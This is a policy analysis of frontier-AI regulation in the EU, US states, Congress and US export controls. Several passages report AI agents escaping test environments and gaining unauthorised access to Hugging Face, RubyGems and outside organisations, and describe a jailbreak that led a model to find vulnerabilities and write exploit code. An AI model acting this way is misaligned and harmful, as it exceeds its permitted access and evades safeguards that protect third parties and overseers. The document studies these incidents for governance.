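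The EU's main triggers, market entry and training computation, also do not depend on how many people use a model. The Act can therefore cover a dangerous model whose only users are fifty companies under contract.

The regulator also learns about a model before its public launch, because the duty to notify begins when the developer knows that its training run will cross the threshold. A regulator that waits for the launch learns about the model when its users do, and a developer with a finished product and an announced date will resist changes. A developer can escape the Act altogether only by giving up European customers, which is hard for any company that has to recover the cost of a frontier model.

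Diversion could still occur. Because the law applies when a model enters the EU market, a developer can respond by withholding the model from Europe or delaying its release there. Regulators and the public don't always know when this happens, even though a model's availability determines whether the law binds its developer. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Commission declined to comment on which versions of the leading models were available in the EU.

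### Compute, cost and the firms in between

Training computation doesn't measure what a model can do, because a better method can produce the same ability with less computation. A fixed computation threshold may therefore miss a dangerous small model and cover a large mediocre one.

The Act provides ways to correct both errors. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. It must also adjust the threshold when technology makes this necessary. Computation is therefore a sensible first filter, since a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model.

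These answers depend on the Commission finding out about the small model, which its developer has no duty to report on the basis of computation. They also don't help with specialised tools, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. A model that only designs proteins may therefore fall outside the model rules, however dangerous it is. China's rules have a similar gap for a specialist chemistry tool, but there the test is influence on public opinion rather than generality.

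Smaller developers worry more about the cost of compliance than about the method of measurement. A startup whose model took just over 10²³ operations to train must prepare documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, even though the model is far from the frontier. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage exceeds the fixed sum only when turnover is above €500 million, so the maximum for most startups is €15 million.

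The Commission has reduced this burden. It raised the lower threshold tenfold after the draft, and the one-third rule spares almost all firms that adapt existing models. Models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, and Freshfields notes that their developers don't have to retrain them to fix what is technically impossible to change. The expensive duties, such as adversarial testing, apply only to models with systemic risk, and a company that can pay for 10²⁵ operations of training can usually pay for tests too.

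A harder objection is that the law puts nearly all the duties on the developer and few on the firms between the developer and the user. An app maker has to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and it has further duties if its product counts as high-risk, as some hiring tools do. It has no general duty to look for dangerous capabilities. The position of an aggregator that only forwards API requests is even less clear. The Act defines a distributor as a firm that makes an AI *system* available, and a firm that passes on access to a bare model doesn't clearly fit that definition.

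Firms that modify a model can avoid a provider's obligations for a related reason. By Freshfields' account, the principle behind the rule is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and removing the safeguards from a dangerous model might well do that. But the Commission has turned the principle into a threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original model, and a firm can weaken a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of that computation. A firm that makes a model much more dangerous in this way could reasonably conclude that it hasn't become a provider.

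Defenders of the Act can reply that the developer remains responsible for what happens further along the chain. The developer's risk assessment must cover the model's use as well as its development, so the developer has to consider resellers, aggregators and fine-tuning customers before it supplies them. It can write conditions into its contracts and refuse customers who won't accept them. This reply is fair where the model stays on the developer's servers, but much weaker where a customer has its own copy, because the developer can't switch that copy off and may never learn what the customer did to it.

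### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU amended the Act just before enforcement of the model rules began. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was published in the Official Journal on July 24, 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It postponed many duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 and banned some further uses of AI, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The law did not change the definitions of a provider or of placing on the market, so a model enters the market in the same way as before.

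The Omnibus changed who supervises the products built on models. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the model rules, could already supervise a system whose provider also made the model. According to the European Parliament's summary, the Office now has exclusive authority, with some exceptions, over these systems and over those whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's provider. National authorities still supervise most other systems. If OpenAI's chatbot and a German firm's app use the same OpenAI model, the AI Office supervises the model and will generally supervise the chatbot too, while a German authority will generally supervise the app.

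The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines, whereas before it relied on developers to cooperate. The AI Office has limited staff for this work. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* lists 40 people working on AI safety. In late July, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported a new team of 38.

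The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Dozens of companies had to reply, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The monitoring questions bear directly on intermediaries, because a developer that sells through them may see only part of the traffic.

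The requests came weeks after a series of accidents at leading AI laboratories, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) relays the Euronews report in more detail.

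In a separate case, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a report required by the Act. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the report concerned an accident in May, in which OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. A duty to report incidents is of little use if the regulator has to learn about them from someone else.

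The accidents also exposed a disagreement about when the Act begins to apply. It excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, sees no consensus on this. He points out that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on sale, but an agent that breaks out of a test can cause harm without having been sold.

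Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September 11 that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Harshvardhan Pandit, of Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, considers market restriction one of the Act's strongest tools, but he told Soares that a provider could simply say it had shut one model down and moved to another. He would rather regulators specified safeguards in advance, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its developer has fixed the problem.

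## The case for regulating the developer: US state laws and bills in Congress

California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier AI through the company that trains the model. California's law applies to a developer once it begins a large enough training run, so the European disagreement about whether duties can start before a sale hardly arises there. The three states mainly require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious accidents. Bills before Congress would add independent or government testing and powers to stop a release.

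### Becoming a developer and deploying a model

California's SB 53, signed on September 29, 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes fine-tuning and other later training by the developer, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

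To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Some of the Act's duties begin only then, but most don't depend on it:

| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | From the time a company qualifies as one |
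| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Protect employees who report dangers | All frontier developers | From the time a company qualifies as one |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | At all times |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | On discovering an incident |
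| Publish basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses | All frontier developers | On deploying a new or substantially modified model |
| Publish summaries of the model's risk assessments | Large frontier developers | On deploying a new or substantially modified model |

The framework matters most, and the developer writes it. It must explain how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, how the company responds, and how it protects unreleased weights. California doesn't set the danger level, but it can penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework by up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which a developer counts as large.

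The Act requires all frontier developers, large and small, to publish the basic facts and report incidents, but it provides civil penalties only for large developers that fail to do so.

Legislators had considered a stricter bill. Their concessions to opponents included raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030 (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

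### A sale to a single bank

Suppose a large Californian developer offers no public chatbot and sells its newest model to one bank, whose staff use it to summarise loan files. The developer has deployed the model, because the bank is a third party that receives it for use. This is true whether the bank uses the model through an API or a cloud contract, or runs a copy on its own machines.

The developer must publish its report, including a summary of its risk assessment results, by the time the bank gets access. It may redact trade secrets and security details. The report goes on a public website, so app makers and rival banks can read it too. The EU's AI Act does not guarantee downstream firms access to such results, and China would probably not even require a filing for this sale.

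The developer would still have the framework duty if it left the consumer market entirely, because that duty depends on training and revenue, including revenue from business contracts.

Two clauses leave some room. The definition of "deploy" excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. This exclusion plainly covers access for an outside laboratory that tests for dangerous capabilities, but a developer might also describe a long pilot with fifty companies as evaluation. That description would be hard to defend once the companies were paying for the model and relying on it for daily work. The Act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so the terms of a federal contract could override a state duty.

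### Resellers, app makers and firms that fine-tune

SB 53 doesn't bind a reseller, an aggregator or the firm behind the homework app, because none of them has trained a frontier model. When AWS runs Claude in Amazon Bedrock, the law's duties stay with Anthropic. Amazon would be a frontier developer only because of its own large models.

Firms that fine-tune another company's model nearly always fall outside the Act too, because a firm is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computation to reach the threshold. The legal-software company from the European example would have to use five times as much computation before California's law imposed any duties on it.

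A draft statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball treats anyone who fine-tunes a model's weights as the developer of the tuned version. That definition would cover a firm that removes a model's refusals, a case that California and EU law may both miss. It would also cover thousands of harmless projects, so it needs some further threshold to be workable.

The exemption for intermediaries weakens incident reporting. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but the Act does not require a reseller that sees one to tell the developer or the state. The reseller may report voluntarily, since California accepts reports from the public. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, recognised the problem when she signed her state's law. Her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025),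 allows a developer to describe the limits of its knowledge when it reports on a model that an unaffiliated firm has modified.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered only models that exceeded both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts that Governor Kathy Hochul thought the Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amendments, signed on March 27, 2026, adopt California's definition of the models covered. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

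The amended Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to law firm Wiley's client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. "Operating" could include a model that a customer runs in New York after buying it elsewhere, although the duties would still fall on the developer. Before the amendments, JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* noted that the Act doesn't regulate deployers or ordinary users as a separate class.

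New York also gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions each year, which the legislature would then have to enact.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois requires audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that large developers must hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance. Most obligations apply to developers with revenue above $500 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

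The Illinois law also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large developers don't have to publish their frameworks or file pre-deployment reports until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### Companies, models or applications

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses.

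One reason to regulate the company is that many safety decisions aren't specific to one model, such as how well to guard weights, what AI agents may do without supervision, and who inside the company can delay a launch. Rules for individual models must also define when an update counts as a new model, which matters less if the duties apply to the company.

The other reason is that training computation is becoming a worse guide to capability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* explains that it used to serve regulators well because large training runs need scarce chips and energy that governments can track, and because the size of a run roughly predicted what the model could do. Both advantages shrink when progress comes from methods other than larger training runs. A company's accounts still show its revenue and research budget, whichever method it uses.

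SB 53 follows this reasoning only in part, because a company's revenue matters only if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company with $50 billion in revenue would have no duties under the Act if it built the world's most capable model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

People who would regulate only applications argue, as defenders of China's rules do, that regulators in each field know its risks and that this approach leaves research unregulated. They can also argue that a developer can't foresee what a hospital or a bank will do with a general-purpose model. Rules on applications need not favour business contracts over public services, since a bank's loan tool is also an application.

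This argument is good for loan decisions and medical advice but much weaker for dangerous capabilities. Someone who asks a model for help with a biological weapon is already breaking the law and won't be deterred by a rule on chemistry apps. And there was no application to regulate when OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face. To reduce such risks, the law has to place duties on the company that controls the model before anyone builds on it.

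### Small labs, corporate groups and foreign developers

Company-based rules can leave a small firm with a powerful model lightly regulated. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors, no sales, and a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would not be a large developer under SB 53. It would not need a framework, and it would face no civil penalty under the Act for failing to report an incident. California's legislators acknowledged in the Act that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be needed.

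A test based on research spending would cover this laboratory, while one based on capability would also cover a firm that reached the same ability with far less money. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have federal experts develop a capability-based definition and keep it current. But under that definition, a company may not know whether the law applies until it has trained and tested the model. A rule on applications would treat small and large firms alike, but it would apply only after somebody had built a product.

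SB 53 adds up the revenue of all companies under common control, so a rich parent company can't avoid the large-developer duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. But it doesn't expressly add up their computation. If one subsidiary trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and a sister company continued training it with another 6 × 10²⁵, the model would exceed the threshold even though neither company had exceeded it alone. A court might well reject an attempt to avoid the duties this way, because the Act calls for a broad interpretation that serves its purposes.

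It is also unclear whether a sister company counts as a "third party". If it doesn't, a conglomerate could supply a model to all its own businesses without deploying it.

For foreign developers, the main difficulty is enforcement. SB 53's definitions don't depend on where a company is based or where its customers live. Under them, the Hangzhou company from the earlier examples is a frontier developer if its model is large enough, and even its Brazilian chatbot counts as a deployment. But California would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no business in the United States. If that company published its model's weights and an American hosting firm sold access to them, the host would have no duties under SB 53, because it hasn't trained a model. Rules on applications or hosting would at least apply to a firm that American courts can reach.

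### Three bills in Congress

Three federal proposals, none of which is law, would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* on December 4, 2026.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it would bind | Companies that train models above 10²⁶ operations, in the July text | Developers of advanced models | Frontier developers |
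| Main event | Training, then deployment | Release, which needs prior approval | Internal or external deployment |
| Who evaluates | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the company |
| Supply only to businesses | Developer stays bound | Depends on the meaning of "release" | Covered |

The FRONTIER Act is closest to the state laws. Its July version defined a frontier developer as any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. This would cover a developer that sold only to businesses, but not a company that only resold models. Licensed independent organisations would continually assess the companies with the highest revenue and development spending, according to BillTrack50's summary.

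The July text would also have created a public registry of the larger developers and made them disclose their owners to the Commerce Department, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. That would help a regulator trace corporate groups and foreign control. The text would have dealt less well with the small laboratory because officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, according to another post, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. Trahan has since revised the bill, which sets no binding federal safety standards.

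Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. Its reach depends on how it defines release. If the definition resembles California's definition of "deploy", a contract with a single bank would need approval. If it covers only public launches, developers would have a reason to sell privately first.

The SAFE AI Act would avoid this difficulty by having government evaluators test a model before the developer deployed it, even internally. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November, and a discussion draft followed. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an AI agent working for a bank broke into another company's system, the model's developer could be liable even though it had never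 dealt with the victim. Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three bills, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

### Attempts to override the states

President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge the Act. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and New York completed its amendments to the Act in March.

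Congress can override state law, and several drafts in 2026 would have done so. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace the frontier laws of all three states.

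That same week, OpenAI proposed what it called "reverse federalism". Under the plan, as described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Congress would copy the main state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, into federal law and then bar the states from regulating the matter themselves. The federal law would bind much the same companies, but a state could no longer add audits, as Illinois did, or extend the duties to intermediaries.

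The July version of the FRONTIER Act narrowed its override of state law to rules on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and left consumer protection to the states. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected that it would displace state safeguards. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on another draft that would override state law. Two days later, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked senators to set a federal minimum and let states go further, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

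None of these overrides has become law. By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In October, some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through their own bill after the November elections (Hashim and Irwin 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

All three current proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would no longer override stronger state laws, but Obernolte, the Republican who led the July version with her, is not formally a sponsor. Trahan says they are still talking.

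## The case for controlling who gets access: US federal measures

While Congress debated new laws, the executive branch used its existing powers to control who could receive advanced AI. Under such a control, a developer may not give a barred person access to a model through a chatbot, an API or a cloud contract, or as an employee. The Commerce Department applied this kind of control to two Anthropic models in June 2026, and a related one to the chips that run such models in November.

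### A voluntary review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It requires security agencies to build a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

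The order also provides for a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" that will receive it early. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to trusted partners, though press reports often described this as a review before public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no date by which anyone else must get the model, so the government and the developer could keep it among chosen partners indefinitely. For a developer that takes part, supplying a few selected companies is therefore enough to trigger the review, whereas a rule on public services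 would not cover that supply.

The order has other limits. Its benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Under Section 3(c), the order cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence.

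### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on June 9. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

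Selling through intermediaries makes such checks even harder. A developer that supplies an app like Duck.ai, which removes users' IP addresses, can't tell which country a user is in, and even an IP address wouldn't reveal citizenship. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* therefore advised both developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality.

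The government acted because Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration.

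Commerce relaxed the ban in stages. On June 26 it allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), which according to GovConWire were American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations while Anthropic negotiated access for others.

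In return, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a common industry standard.

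Anthropic presented these promises as partly existing work and partly its own proposals. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, which sounds a lot like licensing.

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. It had planned a general launch, but limited access at the government's request and shared the partners' names with officials. Twenty partners got access through Amazon Bedrock, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

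An access rule is much easier to apply to twenty organisations than to hundreds of millions of users, because a developer can check each organisation by hand and each organisation knows its own staff. The control therefore favours business contracts over public services in practice, even though its legal terms are the same for every channel.

### Is an answer an export?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and technical information as well as goods. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found the tool familiar but the breadth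 of the Anthropic directive unprecedented.

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence users from particular countries, including China and Russia. But the ban covered foreign nationals from every country, and Commerce did not explain what military-intelligence use it feared. Commerce also cited a statutory power to impose interim controls on emerging technology.

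The letter covered sending the model out of the country and releasing it to a foreign national. The release clause uses the concept of a "deemed export". If a company in San Francisco shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer working there on a visa, the law treats this as an export to India.

Unlike that engineer, a Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology isn't one either. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes that Congress and BIS built these controls for the transfer of an identifiable item from one party to another, whereas an API is continuously available.

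The Commerce Department's best argument for controlling access is probably that users can distill a model by asking it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. If enough answers can reproduce much of the model's capabilities, giving someone access starts to look like giving them the model itself.

The Harvard Law Review essay replies with an analogy from ordinary software. The rule on deemed exports covers source code, which programmers write and read, but excludes object code, the version a computer runs. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the law doesn't treat access to object code as a release. This is a good argument about the regulations as written but a weaker one about policy, because distillation seems to work well enough for Anthropic to complain repeatedly that Chinese laboratories do it.

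Rozenshtein considers whether individual answers could be exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and an answer that explained how to build a controlled cyber tool might meet that definition. But that would justify controlling particular answers, while the letter named two whole models. To defend a ban on all access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop the dangerous answers.

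Model weights fit export law best, since they are the technology itself. Copying them to a cloud provider's data centre in Frankfurt looks much more like an export than answering a question sent from Frankfurt does. But when the developer runs the model on American servers, a control on weights would mainly affect its foreign employees, who, Rozenshtein notes, might include the people best placed to repair the safeguards.

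In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a specific control category for model weights, 4E091. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, the category covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California later adopted the same threshold. In May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally deleted the category only in November 2026. Commerce therefore had no working category for controlling the models in June, and it used a letter to one company instead.

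Sanctions law might not have worked better. US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the statute that authorizes them bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein takes the vote as a sign that existing law doesn't clearly cover such use. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on June 23, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

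### Renting chips abroad

BIS had a stronger legal basis in November, when it regulated remote access to chips. Chips are goods, so shipping them abroad is clearly an export.

Licence requirements for advanced chips already applied to sales to Chinese companies around the world. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that a seller needs a licence even for a buyer in a third country if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. But a Chinese company could rent time on chips that a Malaysian firm owned. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the new rule, which took effect on November 19, is meant to prevent such arrangements.

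The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in those countries or Macau. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

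990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A data centre in Malaysia could thus rent 500 H100s to a company from Shenzhen without reaching the threshold, but not 1,000. Splitting the 1,000 chips between two sites that work as one wouldn't avoid the threshold, because the rule counts the chips in linked data centres together.

A change of use may also require a licence, for example if the data centre bought its chips for local banks and later wants to rent them to the Shenzhen company. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies there.

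BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written.

### The same customer, buying answers

A Chinese company that can't rent a thousand chips in Malaysia may still be able to buy access to an American model in Singapore. In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed that they supplied advanced AI to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to a Financial Times investigation cited in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026). The sales were legal, even though all three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms that it accuses of ties to the Chinese military.

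The November rule doesn't clearly change this. Generating a model's answers uses computing power, so a data centre that serves a very large Chinese customer might count as providing computing "for" that company. But BIS aimed the rule at companies that rent chips, often to train their own models.

One reason to treat chip rental and model access differently is that a company keeps any model it trains on rented chips, whereas a developer selling access to its model can monitor a customer's requests and close the account. Selling access also brings revenue to the American developer. But the customer can use a frontier model immediately and may be able to distil some of its abilities into a model of its own.

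Anthropic had already adopted a stricter rule in September 2025, when it changed its terms to exclude companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where it doesn't offer its services, such as China. The exclusion applies even if the subsidiary is based elsewhere, such as in Singapore.

The June directive, the November rule and Anthropic's terms all restrict access, but they exclude different people:

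| | June directive | November chip rule | Anthropic's 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Advanced chips for data centres | Anthropic's services |
| Test | Nationality, or country of incorporation | Headquarters of the company or its ultimate parent | Majority ownership |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | Excluded | Its use counts towards the threshold | Excluded |
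| Chinese citizen on a work visa at an American bank | Excluded | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| German hospital | Excluded | Unaffected | Unaffected |

Restricting access by a company's ownership addresses the concern about Chinese companies much better than restricting it by an individual's nationality, and a developer can check ownership before signing a contract. Ownership checks are less useful against unauthorised resellers, which may have acceptable owners and still sell access to anyone.

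None of these tests identifies a dangerous user directly. An American criminal passes all three.

### Why control the recipient

The security argument starts from Mythos 5's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Anthropic wrote that the model does this better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. If somebody found a way around all of them, hundreds of millions of people would have access to something close to Mythos 5.

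Anthropic also accepts that perfect protection against jailbreaks is probably impossible, and that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It tries to make jailbreaks narrow or difficult and to detect them quickly. That may well be enough for ordinary misuse, but an attack on a power grid can do damage before the developer closes the account.

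A temporary limit on access gives defenders time. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within weeks. The executive order follows the same logic, because operators of critical infrastructure can use a covered model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have it. This extra time is valuable even if every other developer reaches the same capability a few months later.

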